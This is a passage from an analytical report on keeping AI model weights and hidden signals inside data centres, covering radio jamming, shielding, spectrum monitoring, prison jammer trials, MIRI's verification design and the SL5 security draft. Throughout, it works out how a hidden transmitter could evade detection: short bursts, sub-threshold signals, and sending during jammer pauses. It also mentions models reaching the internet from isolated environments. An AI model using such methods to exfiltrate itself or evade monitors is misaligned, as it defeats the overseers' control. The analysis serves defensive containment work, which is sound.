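The implant research supports two of MIRI's design choices, the first of which is unpredictable noise. If the hostile receiver in the worked example could cancel 32 dB of the jamming, as the implant shield did, the link's capacity would rise from 115 kbit/s to about 57 Mbit/s. The noise therefore has to come from a random source that neither the servers' owner nor the AI system can read, and the defender must never reuse a recording of it.

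A second approach is to place the jammer beside the suspected source. As Gollakota and colleagues showed, the signal and the noise then fade together on their way to a distant receiver, so the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is about the same wherever the receiver is, and the defender doesn't have to find it. Directional aerials also lose most of their value because both signals come from almost the same direction. The drawback is that the jammer has no advantage in distance, so it must transmit with more power than the source. A 1-watt jammer next to a 100-milliwatt transmitter gives a J/S of 10 dB.

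MIRI's design puts directional jammers inside the enclosure, aimed at individual racks. Its formula for the maximum data rate multiplies the benefit of the shielding by the benefit of the jamming. This is correct when the metal weakens the signal but not the jamming noise. For example, if two neighboring racks have a metal sheet between them and a jammer aimed at each, the sheet weakens a signal sent from one rack to the other but not the noise at the receiver. The formula overstates the protection against a receiver outside the enclosure, because the walls weaken the noise as well as the signal.

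Against incoming commands, however, shielding and jamming do add up, because the walls weaken a command from outside but not the signal from a jammer inside with the hidden receiver. With 60 dB of shielding around the racks, an outsider 100 metres away would need a 1-kilowatt transmitter and an aerial with 20 dB of gain to reach the 1,150 bits per second that a 100-milliwatt sender had without the walls.

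An internal jammer also helps when the shielding fails, such as when someone opens a door, because its noise escapes along with the signal. The theft through a busy door described earlier would take 11 days without a jammer. If the link used a 20 MHz channel, a 1-watt jammer next to the transmitter would extend that to more than a year, and a 100-watt jammer would extend it to about a century.

The jammer's power is also limited because the servers must work in the noise. MIRI says the jamming can be orders of magnitude stronger than the racks' usual emissions without harming the electronics, but it reports no test. Manufacturers commonly check computer equipment against radio fields of 3 volts per metre. At two metres, a 1-watt jammer with a plain aerial produces about 2.7 volts per metre, and a 100-watt jammer produces 27. Reflections from the metal walls would raise both figures, while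 the servers' metal cases would reduce what reaches the circuits. An operator would have to measure how much noise the racks tolerate before relying on the higher power. The enclosure keeps most of the noise away from the neighbours, which also affects whether the jamming is legal.

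## Jamming in real buildings: evidence from prisons

Prisons want to jam phones because inmates use smuggled ones to run crimes from their cells. Prison jamming trials are the best-documented civilian record of jamming inside a fixed site, and they provide evidence on how sharply jamming stops at a building's walls. The record is short because only federal agencies could legally operate jammers without special permission until the FCC voted in November 2026 to let state and local prisons use them.

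South Carolina obtained that permission for a single demonstration at a maximum-security prison in 2008. A briefcase-sized device shut down phones around an auditorium while service outside continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC gives state prisons the go-ahead to jam signals from contraband cellphones*. The audience was journalists and officials, and ABC News' *Feds* notes that the device did not have to cover a prison dormitory. The continued service outside is also weak evidence of how far the interference spread.

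### What NTIA measured

Better evidence comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the US government's use of radio. Its engineers worked with the federal Bureau of Prisons to measure three jammers in prison buildings. They recorded radio power with the jammer on and with it off, to compare the jamming with the phone networks' signals.

| | Cumberland, Maryland, 2010 | Cumberland, 2018 | Broad River, South Carolina, 2019 |
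|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Two-storey building, 30 × 8 m | One cell | Half a cell block |
| Position of aerials | Four, above the ceilings | Utility closet beside the cell | Utility shaft between cells |
| Power to the aerials, per band | 15.8 W | 0.9 W | 2 W |
| Bands (MHz) | 869–894, 1930–1990 | 729–757, 869–894, 1930–1990, 2110–2155 | Same four as in 2018 |
| Jamming indoors | Much stronger than phone signals | Much stronger than phone signals | 35–40 dB stronger than phone signals |
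| Jamming outdoors | Measurable 127 m from the building | Weaker than phone signals at 6.1 m and 30.5 m | 0–10 dB stronger than phone signals at 20 m and 40 m |

The 2010 jammer was by far the most powerful. Sanders and Johnk could still measure its signal at the farthest point their vehicle could reach (*Emission Measurements of a Cellular and PCS Jammer at a Prison Facility*, 2010). They did not detect it in the GPS and federal two-way radio bands they checked, so the jammer's filters seem to have kept its signal out of frequencies far from those it jammed.

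For the 2018 test, the manufacturer put a much weaker jammer, about the size of two shoeboxes, next to a single cell. In *Emission Measurements of a Contraband Wireless Device Jammer at a Federal Prison*, Sanders, Johnk and Drocella (2018) found that the jammer's signal dominated inside the cell but was weaker than the phone signals outdoors. The manufacturer had also covered the cell's window with reflective film from a hardware shop, and NTIA did not know how much the film helped.

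At Broad River, the installer placed 14 jammers in concrete shafts on two floors, but only one ran during the measurements. Sanders, Sanders and Carroll (2019), in *Emission Measurements of a Contraband Wireless Device Jammer at a State Prison*, measured it near the entrance to the cell block and at two points outside. In the lowest band, the jamming was about 15 dB weaker 20 metres outside the wall than at the indoor position, while the phone signals were about 15 dB stronger. The jammer's advantage over the phone signals therefore fell from 40 dB to 10 dB. How well a prison can confine its jamming thus depends partly on the phone coverage outside.

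### The dispute over where jamming stops

Prison officials say the jamming stayed inside. The Justice Department said people could make calls one foot outside the Broad River housing unit. Bryan Stirling, who ran South Carolina's prisons at the time, lost a phone call at the doorway as he walked into the unit. He described a "virtual curtain" with no interference outside, according to The Post and Courier's *Cellphone jamming test in SC prison successful, federal report confirms*.

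The industry draws the opposite conclusion from the same test. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), which represents equipment makers, told the FCC in December 2025 that the test had shown a risk of harmful interference at 20 and 40 metres. TIA was citing CTIA, the wireless carriers' trade body, which also objected that nobody had tried to find out how far the risk extends.

Both sides of the jamming debate claim more than NTIA found. Sanders and colleagues wrote that they could not judge whether the jammer worked indoors or did damage outdoors, because engineers had no accepted thresholds for how much jamming stops a phone or harms its service. They regarded test calls as anecdotal, since a call can connect even when the service is degraded. The Route Fifty article *Cellphone jammer targets illicit calls by prisoners* (2018) reported that NTIA said the 2018 test had blocked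 phones in the cell and left service unimpeded 20 feet outside, but NTIA's report had declined to assess either point.

CTIA is right about the missing distance. With no obstacles in the way, jamming that is 10 dB stronger than the phone signals at 40 metres would equal them at about 130 metres and be 10 dB weaker at about 400 metres. Buildings and trees would shorten those distances, but phones could lose some service even where the jamming is the weaker signal.

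NTIA also did not measure several jammers at once. If all 14 at Broad River ran on one frequency, their combined power would be up to 11 dB higher than one jammer's. The manufacturer designed the system to avoid this by pairing each jammer with a receiver that switches it on for a minute or two when it detects a nearby phone. NTIA could not test this mode in a working prison.

Later trials have not settled the matter. In November 2026, CTIA told the FCC that recent testing at a South Carolina prison had shown interference with lawful communications inside and outside the facility (Keith, 2026, *Wireless Industry Seeks Changes to FCC's Proposed Prison Phone Jamming Rules*). Two days after that article appeared, South Carolina's corrections director, Joel Anderson, said the state's tests had blocked signals in housing areas without affecting reception outside (Keith, 2026, *FCC to Vote on Prison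 Cell Phone Jamming Rule Thursday, Carr Says*). Both parties have a stake in the answer, and a better test would measure the signal from a complete installation out to the distance where it no longer matters.

### Emergency calls and equipment faults

A jammer that fills a phone band with interference blocks emergency calls by guards as readily as calls by inmates. TIA warned that jamming could also endanger outside responders during a prison riot. CTIA said it also puts emergency alerts, medical monitors and automatic crash notifications at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CTIA Reiterates Opposition to FCC Prison Jamming Plan* (2026).

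Police and fire radios in the United States often use frequencies right next to commercial phone bands, so public-safety groups told the FCC that any jammer would need extremely narrow filters (FCC, *Promoting Technological Solutions to Combat Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities*, 2025). The Broad River test supports their concern. Sanders and colleagues found that the jammer strayed past the edge of each of the four bands they had requested. They could not explain why, since the installer's staff were controlling it from Florida by mobile phone.

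An association of emergency-call officials asked the FCC to require a "stop buzzer" that would quickly halt jamming after a legitimate complaint. *No Bars Behind Bars* (Gantert, 2026) reports that the FCC agreed. A data centre could use a similar switch, along with wired emergency phones inside the jammed area. But anyone who triggered the switch with a false alarm would open a gap in the containment, so the switch should shut down the servers at the same time.

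A jammer can also stop working, which is harder to notice. The 2018 device shut off as soon as someone unplugged it, and its operators allowed 20 minutes for it to warm up and stabilise before each measurement. If a data centre's jammer took that long to recover from a power cut, a hidden link running at 100 million bits per second could send about a fifth of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. An operator can guard against this with a separate receiver that checks for the jamming noise and cuts power to the servers if the noise stops.

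### Effectiveness and cost

Some prisons use managed access instead of jamming. *Carr Expected to Advance FCC Prison Cellphone Jamming Rules* (Keith, 2026) reports that Anderson said South Carolina's system was about 80 to 85 percent effective, but it does not report how the department measured this. It also reports that Shane Martin, who chairs the state senate's corrections committee, wrote that inmates keep finding ways around managed access, scanners and drone detection. There is no comparable percentage for jamming, because the NTIA tests measured radio power rather than the share of calls that failed.

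South Carolina has also used detectors to identify phones, then asked carriers to disable them. Carriers disabled roughly 2,600 devices at six prisons in 2024, but officials found the process cumbersome and incomplete, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Keeping phones out may have helped more. South Carolina confiscated about 7,500 phones and accessories in 2016–17, before it began putting up 50-foot nets to stop people throwing packages over prison fences, and about 3,900 in the year before the 2019 report. Confiscations are an imperfect measure, since they also fall when staff search less.

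The Urban Institute, a US think-tank, estimated in 2023 that a system would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million per facility. WVTF's *FCC votes to allow contraband cell phone jamming at state prisons* (2026), which cites the figure, appears to mean jammers but refers only to "the technology". The carriers argued to the FCC that jamming done properly would cost as much as managed access. ITIF, a technology-policy think-tank, warns in its *Letter to FCC Regarding Combating Contraband Wireless Device Use in Correctional Facilities* (2026) that a jammer may look cheaper only because its price leaves out the harm its interference does to people nearby.

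Even the upper estimate is less than MIRI's figure of $4 million for a single AI rack. The comparison is rough, because a prison must cover many more rooms than a server hall but only has to block phones. Still, price is unlikely to stop an AI developer from installing jammers.

The Urban Institute also pointed out that a jammed phone can still take photographs, record sound and store documents, and that someone can carry the files out on the phone or a memory card. The problem is even greater for model weights, since a one-terabyte card the size of a fingernail can hold 14 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model.

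### How far the results apply to a data centre

The prison trials support putting low-power jammers close to the target. They also show that an operator has to measure the jamming on site. Sanders and colleagues stressed that their results depended on the particular jammer and building. NTIA's method of comparing power with the jammer on and off would work just as well around a server hall. A data centre with a metal enclosure should be able to confine its jamming much better than a concrete prison, whose walls seem to have weakened phone signals by only 15 to 20 dB at Broad River.

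The results are much less useful for judging whether a jammer would stop a hidden transmitter. All the bands in the NTIA tests carry signals from base stations to phones, so the jammers interfered only with the phones' reception. That would not stop a transmitter that needs no replies. The tests also left out the 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi band and every other frequency such a transmitter might use.

The Broad River jammer also relied on how phones organise their signals. It swept across one band for 10 microseconds, then spent 30 microseconds on the other three. In the lowest band, it would jam a 20 MHz channel for only about 7 of every 40 microseconds. That is enough to hit every symbol of a 4G signal, because each symbol lasts about 67 microseconds. A link designed to tolerate short interruptions could keep most of its capacity, so a jammer at a data centre would need to transmit continuous noise.

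Even continuous noise at the levels measured inside Broad River would leave a 20 MHz channel with a theoretical capacity of about 3 to 9 kbit/s, enough for short commands.

Prisons can also tolerate more failure than AI laboratories. Blocking 80 percent of illicit calls from a prison makes it harder for inmates to organise crime, but a laboratory may lose a model or an encryption key through one successful link. If each method had an 80 to 85 percent chance of failing, someone who tried ten independent methods would have an 80 to 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

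## Detection, and a design that combines shielding, jamming and inspection

Shields and jammers can fail without anyone noticing, so an operator also needs to know whether anything is transmitting. Receivers can detect an active transmitter, but finding one that is switched off takes a physical search.

### Monitoring the radio spectrum

Spectrum monitoring starts with a baseline. Staff record how much power a receiver picks up at each frequency while they believe the site has no hidden transmitters, then look for changes. If a transmitter is already running during that recording, its signal becomes part of the baseline, so a physical search should come first.

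A strong new signal is easy to see, but a weak one raises the average noise power only slightly, and the noise itself fluctuates. If a receiver averages the power over a bandwidth B for a time T, the random error falls to about 1/√(BT) of the noise power. For a 20 MHz channel and one second, the error is about 0.02%, so in theory the receiver can detect a signal about 30 dB below the noise.

In practice, the receiver's gain drifts with temperature, and the servers' own emissions change with their workload. If these effects shift the noise level by 0.1 dB, or 2.3%, further averaging will not reliably reveal a signal weaker than that shift. By the Shannon–Hartley theorem, a signal just below this limit could still carry about 660 kbit/s, enough to send the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples in ten days.

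That figure assumes that the hostile receiver gets as strong a signal as the defender's sensor. A sensor two metres from the racks gets 2,500 times as much power as a similar receiver 100 metres away. If the transmitter is weak enough that the sensor doesn't detect it, the distant receiver can get only about 270 bit/s, or 27 kbit/s with an aerial that has 20 dB of gain. Several cheap sensors among the racks may therefore be more useful than one excellent receiver on the roof.

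Short transmissions are harder to catch because many receivers examine one channel at a time. Suppose a scanner steps through 6 GHz of spectrum in 20 MHz channels, spending a millisecond on each. One sweep takes 0.3 seconds, so the scanner has about a 4% chance of being tuned to the right channel during a 10-millisecond burst. At 100 million bits per second, that burst carries 125 kilobytes.

If the transmitter sends one burst a minute, a scanner has about a 90% chance of detecting it in an hour of continuous scanning, but only about a 30% chance during a ten-minute walk-through. Receivers that monitor the whole band at once would do much better, but they cost more and produce far more data.

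In Bastille's *AI Data Centers & The New Security Landscape*, the company's technology chief, Brett Walkenhorst, described a rogue cellular hotspot in a server rack that sent data out in short bursts. This is an anecdote from a seller of monitoring equipment, but sending data in short bursts is an obvious way to avoid occasional scans.

### Finding where a signal comes from

Once staff detect a signal, they have to find its source. They can measure its bearing with directional aerials in two places, and the transmitter should be where the two bearing lines cross. A bearing error of 5 degrees at 20 metres shifts the estimate by about 1.7 metres, nearly the width of three racks.

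Another method compares the signal's arrival time at several sensors. Radio waves travel 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so telling one 0.6-metre rack from the next requires timing to about two nanoseconds. That is hard with a 20 MHz signal, whose shortest features last roughly 50 nanoseconds, although a strong signal allows finer timing.

Metal surfaces make both methods less reliable because a reflection can be stronger than the direct signal. Staff can instead move a handheld receiver along the racks and look for the strongest reading, or switch off one rack at a time until the signal disappears. A transmitter with its own battery would keep working after its rack was switched off.

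### Searching for devices that are switched off

A spectrum monitor cannot detect a transmitter while it is not transmitting. Specialists who search offices for bugs use a non-linear junction detector, which sends out a radio wave and listens for responses at two or three times the wave's frequency. Semiconductors produce these responses even without power. The method can find a recorder inside a plaster wall, but it is of little use on a server, which is full of legitimate semiconductors.

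Inspectors need a trusted example to compare servers against. MIRI recommends X-raying components and looking for differences from the official design, a technique that electronics buyers already use to find counterfeit parts. An X-ray could reveal an extra chip or aerial, but it would probably not show that a supplier had changed the software in a legitimate chip or that software could wake a radio included in the approved design.

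### US rules for secure rooms

The US government has a long-standing programme of searches for hidden devices, called technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM). It applies to sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms for highly classified intelligence governed by ICD 705. *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), includes a checklist for recording whether a room has had a TSCM inspection, who did it, and whether the problems were corrected. Under the same specifications, occupants, visitors and their belongings "may be subject to screening and inspections".

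In 2023, after prosecutors charged Air National Guard member Jack Teixeira with sharing military secrets online, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered "appropriate electronic device detection systems and mitigation measures" for SCIFs, according to PBS's *Pentagon plans to protect classified information with tighter controls after documents leak*. The word "appropriate" leaves open what a detector must be able to find. PBS also reports that Teixeira began by typing out classified documents and later removed some. A radio detector would not have caught either activity.

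The U.S. Navy's *NAVADMIN 169/23* (2023) applied Austin's order to Navy SCIFs. It bans personal devices that can record, store or transmit data, including fitness rings, and directs commanders to search belongings at random as people enter and leave. It also requires radio shielding on the walls, floor, ceiling, windows and doors of every new SCIF. Staff can seek approval for medical devices such as insulin pumps and hearing aids. Many of these devices contain radios, which complicates monitoring because a detector has to distinguish an approved glucose monitor from a transmitter that imitates one.

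*Commercial Wireless Local-Area Network Devices, Systems, and Technologies* (2025), an instruction from the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War), contains the most detailed public rules on continuous monitoring. It bans radio devices, including Wi-Fi, from SCIFs unless an intelligence-community committee grants a waiver. Wherever the department runs Wi-Fi, its staff have to scan for unauthorised Wi-Fi devices 24 hours a day and be able to locate them to within a distance set by the responsible official. For unclassified networks only, that official may allow occasional walk-throughs with handheld scanners instead if continuous scanning is infeasible or unwarranted.

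A DoD rule reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The site must conduct continuous wireless Intrusion Detection System (IDS) scanning* (2023) requires wireless intrusion detection whether or not a site has an authorised wireless network. *A Guide to Securing Networks for Wi-Fi*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends the same for every network.

A site can follow the 2025 instruction and still miss a hidden transmitter, because DoD does not require these systems to monitor anything except Wi-Fi. According to the instruction's glossary, they may also have difficulty with wireless devices with modified frequencies. The rules are a good model for continuous operation and a planned response, but an AI developer worried about cellular modems or purpose-built radios would need to monitor much more of the spectrum.

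The SCIF standards are changing. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) calls the latest overhaul the largest since 2010, with significant changes to address radio-frequency and electromagnetic threats. In *Modernizing the Secure Area*, Fisher (2026), a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, reports that all SCIFs in the United States must comply with ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Fisher also claims that a properly built SCIF is immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping. That is hard to accept, since SCIFs need TSCM searches and the foil barriers described earlier are modest.

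### What false alarms cost

A monitor that checks 300 channels every second makes about 26 million checks a day. If random noise triggers a false alarm once in a million checks, staff get about 26 false alarms a day. Raising the detection threshold from 4.8 to 6 standard deviations would reduce this to about one every six weeks and lower sensitivity by only 1 dB.

Harmless devices are a bigger problem for detection than random noise. According to Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, detectors in lobbies often raise false alarms and miss serious threats, while systems that decode a device's data packets have "zero false alarms". Decoding shows that a wireless device sent the packet, but not that the device is inside the secure area or doing anything wrong. A purpose-built transmitter may also use a format that the system cannot decode.

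The cost of a false alarm also depends on the response to it. If a group of eight AI racks costs $32 million and lasts four years, each hour of downtime wastes about $900 of its value. An operator can afford one false shutdown a month for a single group, but a training run may use hundreds of groups at once. An hour with 100 groups idle costs about $90,000, which would tempt the operator to lower the alarm's sensitivity.

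### The MIRI design

MIRI's design, published on 29 May 2026, combines detection with shielding, jamming and inspection. It is meant for the treaty case described earlier, in which a data centre's owner may try to send data around the inspectors' monitors, but only where detection is unlikely.

The enclosure around each group of eight racks has metal on at least five sides, and metal sheets under the racks may be enough for the floor. Inside the enclosure, a sensor sits behind each directional jammer, with a small metal plate between them. The power filters, coolant tank and optical equipment described earlier protect the cables and pipes. Gaps and vibration mounts stop sound from passing between racks through solid objects.

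Several measures would protect the defences themselves. Teams from different organisations would guard the site and watch one another. Clear resin filled with reflective particles would protect the filters' electronics, because an intruder who broke the resin could not easily reproduce its random pattern. MIRI also considers an owner who tunnels under the building and drills up into a server. It proposes placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which would shatter when the drill reached it.

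### Deriving the limit on hidden data

The radio part of the design rests on a short calculation. Let P be the most power a hidden transmitter can use without sensors or inspectors finding it. Let a be the fraction that remains after shielding, so 20 dB of attenuation makes a equal to 0.01. The signal power is then at most P·a. If jamming contributes noise power J, the noise is at least J, and therefore

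SNR ≤ P·a/J

Capacity rises with SNR, so putting this limit into the Shannon–Hartley formula gives

C ≤ B log2(1 + P·a/J)

P and J have to be comparable. This is simplest when the jammer and the transmitter are the same distance from the hostile receiver, so that distance weakens both equally. J also has to be the noise left after the receiver has removed as much as it can, for instance by pointing its aerial away from the jammer. If the walls weaken the jamming as much as the signal, as they do for a receiver outside the enclosure, the factor a cancels out of the ratio.

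The table applies the formula to a receiver in a neighbouring rack two metres away, with metal between the racks and a jammer on the receiver's side. The link must carry 1 kbit/s over 1 GHz of bandwidth, which requires an SNR of about −62 dB. The calculation uses plain aerials at 2.4 GHz and ignores reflections.

| Undetected transmitter power (P) | Attenuation needed without a jammer | With a 1-watt jammer | With a 100-watt jammer |
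|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliwatts | 120 dB | 52 dB | 32 dB |
| 1 milliwatt | 100 dB | 32 dB | 12 dB |
| 10 microwatts | 80 dB | 12 dB | None |

The mathematics is sound, but a designer cannot calculate P because it depends on how well the sensors and inspectors perform against a capable opponent. The only way to estimate it is to have skilled people try to beat them. Until someone does, designers can use the formula to set requirements for the sensors but not to predict how well the design will work.

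### Listening through the jamming

The sensors have to pick up a weak signal next to a powerful jammer. Military engineers call this look-through, and MIRI describes two forms of it.

In interrupted look-through, the jammer pauses briefly while the sensor listens. Suppose both are two metres from a rack. A transmitter there keeps receiving the jamming signal for about 6.7 nanoseconds after the jammer stops, and anything it sends before then takes another 6.7 to reach the sensor. Even a transmitter that reacted instantly would therefore be exposed for about 13 nanoseconds. On this basis, MIRI suggests that pauses could be too short for an attacker to stop transmitting in time to avoid detection.

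A metal enclosure weakens that argument because echoes of the jamming continue after the jammer stops. If they take half a microsecond to fade, a fast transmitter may have time to detect the drop in noise and shut off before the sensor can pick up its signal. Material that absorbs radio waves would shorten the echoes. The method is easier to use against ultrasound, which takes about 6 milliseconds to travel two metres through air.

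Pauses also give the hostile receiver a chance to pick up a signal. If the jammer is off 0.1% of the time, a link that could carry 100 million bits per second without jamming could average 100,000. But the transmitter would have to send during the pauses, when the sensor can best detect it. Pausing at random times makes the pauses even harder to exploit.

Continuous look-through keeps the jammer on while the sensor listens. The sensor receives a copy of the noise, or the secret number from which the jammer generates it, and subtracts the noise from what it picks up. MIRI reports that commodity radios have achieved 39 dB of suppression this way, a factor of about 8,000, which is somewhat better than the 32 dB that Gollakota and colleagues measured with their medical shield.

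Suppose the metal plate lets only a ten-thousandth of a 1-watt jammer's power into the sensor. Without cancellation, a transmitter two metres away would need about 4 watts to match the jamming noise in the sensor. With 39 dB of cancellation, it would need only half a milliwatt. If the sensor can detect a 2.3% rise in the remaining noise, as in the earlier example, the transmitter has to stay below about 12 microwatts to avoid detection. The metal between the racks then needs to provide only about 12 dB of attenuation.

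A more powerful jammer would not improve this result. At 100 watts, the noise left after cancellation is also 100 times stronger, so a transmitter can use 100 times more power without standing out, and the ratio of P to J stays the same. To improve the result, the defender would have to improve the cancellation, put more metal in front of the sensor, or use pauses as well.

MIRI gives the 39 dB figure without a bandwidth. Cancelling noise across 1 GHz is much harder than across a narrow channel, because the effect of each echo on the noise varies with frequency. The echoes also change when a fan turns or someone opens a door. A prototype inside a working enclosure might therefore achieve much less than 39 dB, and other parts of the design would have to make up the difference.

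### How the layers support one another

The table shows why MIRI can accept a cheap enclosure. Against a 100-milliwatt transmitter, adding a 1-watt jammer reduces the required attenuation from 120 dB, which is beyond most real enclosures, to 52 dB. Sensors reduce it further by forcing the transmitter to use less power. The enclosure also keeps most of the jamming inside and blocks signals from phones and other outside sources, so the sensors pick up less background signal and raise fewer false alarms.

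Jamming can also help staff maintain the enclosure. A receiver outside the wall should pick up very little of the jamming noise from inside, so a gradual rise would be a sign of a worn door seal. This partly answers an objection from Bastille, which said in a webinar that shielding is too expensive and likely to degrade, and recommended monitoring instead. Bastille has also announced that Oracle will use its detectors across Oracle's AI cloud. Monitoring is a sensible addition, but on its own it may raise an alarm only after the data has left.

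Physical searches mainly limit what equipment an attacker can use. Strong jamming pushes the attacker towards more powerful transmitters or larger directional aerials, which inspectors are more likely to find. An ultrasonic transmitter is also hard to hide because it has to be exposed to air and has no legitimate purpose in an AI server.

MIRI also suggests regularly erasing the servers' memory. If inspectors erased everything once a week, an owner smuggling a forbidden model into the racks at 5 kbit/s could accumulate at most 378 megabytes of it. This works only if the data can't be stored elsewhere, so inspectors have to look for undeclared hard drives.

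The layers are not fully independent. The same guards protect the enclosure, jammers and sensors, and could weaken all of them at once if they were corrupt. A stolen copy of the jamming noise would help the hostile receiver as much as it helps the sensor. Adding up the decibels is reasonable for separate physical barriers, but it does not account for failures like these.

### Inspecting a random sample

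Inspectors cannot take apart every server, so MIRI proposes checking a random sample. If a fraction p of the devices contains hidden hardware, the chance that one randomly chosen device is clean is 1 − p. The chance that n devices are all clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For example, if 10% of racks contain a hidden transmitter and inspectors check ten, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one. The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the whole site and that inspectors always recognise a violation.

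| Share of racks with hidden hardware | 10 racks inspected | 59 racks inspected | 299 racks inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

If inspectors recognise only half of the hidden devices they examine, the 65% in the example falls to 40%. Keeping their methods secret may partly compensate, because the owner then cannot know what they would miss. MIRI wants to keep the sensors' full capabilities secret for the same reason.

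Sampling works best against large-scale cheating, because an owner who wanted to train a forbidden model across hundreds of racks would need hidden hardware in many of them. But one rack can hold a finished model, so a thief could need just one hidden transmitter for a few weeks. If one of 1,000 racks is compromised, inspecting ten at random gives a 1% chance of finding it. Monthly inspections would raise the chance to about 45% over five years. That might deter a cautious government but would do little to stop the thief.

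Innocent discrepancies are another problem. The US inspection of about 30 power inverters described earlier found two discrepancies that officials judged unintentional. If data-centre components had the same rate, a sample of ten would contain at least one discrepancy about half the time. A treaty would need a way to investigate such findings before anyone treated them as cheating.

### What the cost estimate leaves out

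MIRI estimates that the parts for each group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the group's $32 million price. The range is wide mainly because of the power filters. MIRI based the lower figure on the cost of a filter's main components, doubled to allow for assembly and testing.

For a site with 1,000 racks, the estimate is $4.4 million to $19 million. MIRI acknowledges that this excludes guards and inspections. Keeping one guard post staffed around the clock takes about five people. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, ten posts would cost $5 million a year, more than the low estimate for all the parts.

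Destroying hardware to inspect it could cost far more. Ten racks are worth $40 million, two to nine times the price of the parts for the whole site. Inspectors could reduce the cost by destroying only cheap components that make good hiding places, or by taking racks apart and then returning them to service. MIRI is unsure whether even a full teardown would give the defender an advantage against the best-hidden devices.

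The estimate is also too low to cover the strictest optical defence for large training runs. MIRI's range for that defence starts at 1% of the servers' price. At that level, the transceivers would cost $320,000 per group, more than double the upper estimate. The total is more plausible for a site that only runs finished models.

All these costs could still be small compared with the value of the racks. But the claim that the defence costs less than 1% applies only to its parts, so using that figure as the price of running an inspection regime would be misleading.

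### How far to trust the design

The design came from a three-week desk study, and nobody has built it. MIRI says governments would probably want a prototype, and a team trying to defeat it, before relying on the design. Such a test should measure how much jamming the racks tolerate, how well look-through works among moving fans and metal walls, and how much data all the remaining channels can carry together. MIRI claims that its list of possible channels is comprehensive, but calls this a strong claim and invites people to find gaps.

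The design is a reasonable starting point for treaty verification, where a leak of a few kilobits per second may be tolerable. It is less suitable for containing an AI system, because an alarm cannot recall data that has already been sent. If guards took five minutes to respond to a 5 kbit/s leak, about 60 pages of text could get out. An automatic switch that cut the servers' power within 10 milliseconds would limit the leak to about 50 bits, but every false alarm would also shut the servers down.

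An AI laboratory has an advantage over treaty inspectors because it chooses its own hardware and wants the containment to work. It can remove known radios, keep spare parts under guard and open any server. It could also set a stricter limit on the radio leak. Reducing the leak from 1 kbit/s to 40 bit/s takes about 14 dB more attenuation or jamming, which may be affordable. But at that level, the low-frequency magnetic fields that MIRI's design does not address could carry more data than the radio link, so the laboratory would have to weaken them too.

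## What AI security standards and laboratories do now

In March 2026 a group of security specialists published a draft standard that would put AI developers' most valuable servers in shielded racks, inside shielded rooms, on a network with no outside connection. In the following months, models from several developers reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be isolated. The known routes were network connections, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since restricted their models' internet access.

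### The Security Level 5 draft

The draft is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, mentioned earlier for its use of the NSA's shielding specification. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The term comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND. Thiergart and colleagues picture an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

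Radio is a small part of that threat. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists leaked emissions and planted portable devices among the possible attacks, along with wiretaps, misconfigured systems, poorly guarded copies of data and flaws in machine-learning software.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, wrote the draft with advice from data-centre companies, government specialists and AI laboratories. The task force thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security by name, but adds that they do not necessarily endorse everything in the text. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by IST, the think-tank involved in the project, says there will also be a roadmap for reaching this level of security.

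Version 0.1 is a preliminary draft and covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and new chip features. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. A laboratory that has not already planned a suitable building could not meet that deadline.

An SL5 network has no connection to outside networks, but it can span several sites, including a city office. Each link between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that each occupy a single facility and run only tested and signed code.

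### What the draft requires against radio

All the hardware on an SL5 network has to be in "Red Zones", rooms built to a subset of ICD 705, the SCIF rules described earlier. The subset depends on whether the laboratory is guarding only against the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage, AI systems acting on their own and the theft of research ideas.

Red Zones also need TEMPEST measures: radio shielding around the perimeter and dedicated power conditioning, which stops outsiders from learning anything from the power line. They can't have windows unless safety codes require them. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. All equipment must use cables, and any wireless hardware must be "physically removed or disabled". A laboratory worried about its own AI system should remove the wireless hardware rather than just disable it, because of the risk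 from dormant radios described earlier.

Thiergart and colleagues also require shielded racks for servers that process the most sensitive models, because a hostile state could read the servers' emissions and an advanced AI model might be able to vary those emissions to send messages. The racks must provide 100 dB of shielding between 1 kHz and 10 GHz, under the NSA specification or an equivalent.

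That number is doubtful at both ends of the frequency range. The manufacturer's datasheet described earlier, for rooms sold to the same specification, lists only 20 dB against magnetic fields at 1 kHz. At radio frequencies, MIRI doubts that enclosures around AI racks can reach 100 dB and relies on jammers to make up the difference, but the SL5 draft does not mention jamming. The draft lists the required attenuation as an open question, so a later version may accept less. It also leaves open whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

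The draft contains no measures specifically against misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a system as a kind of insider and expect defences against states to cover much of the risk. This is reasonable for weight theft, since the file is the same size whoever sends it.

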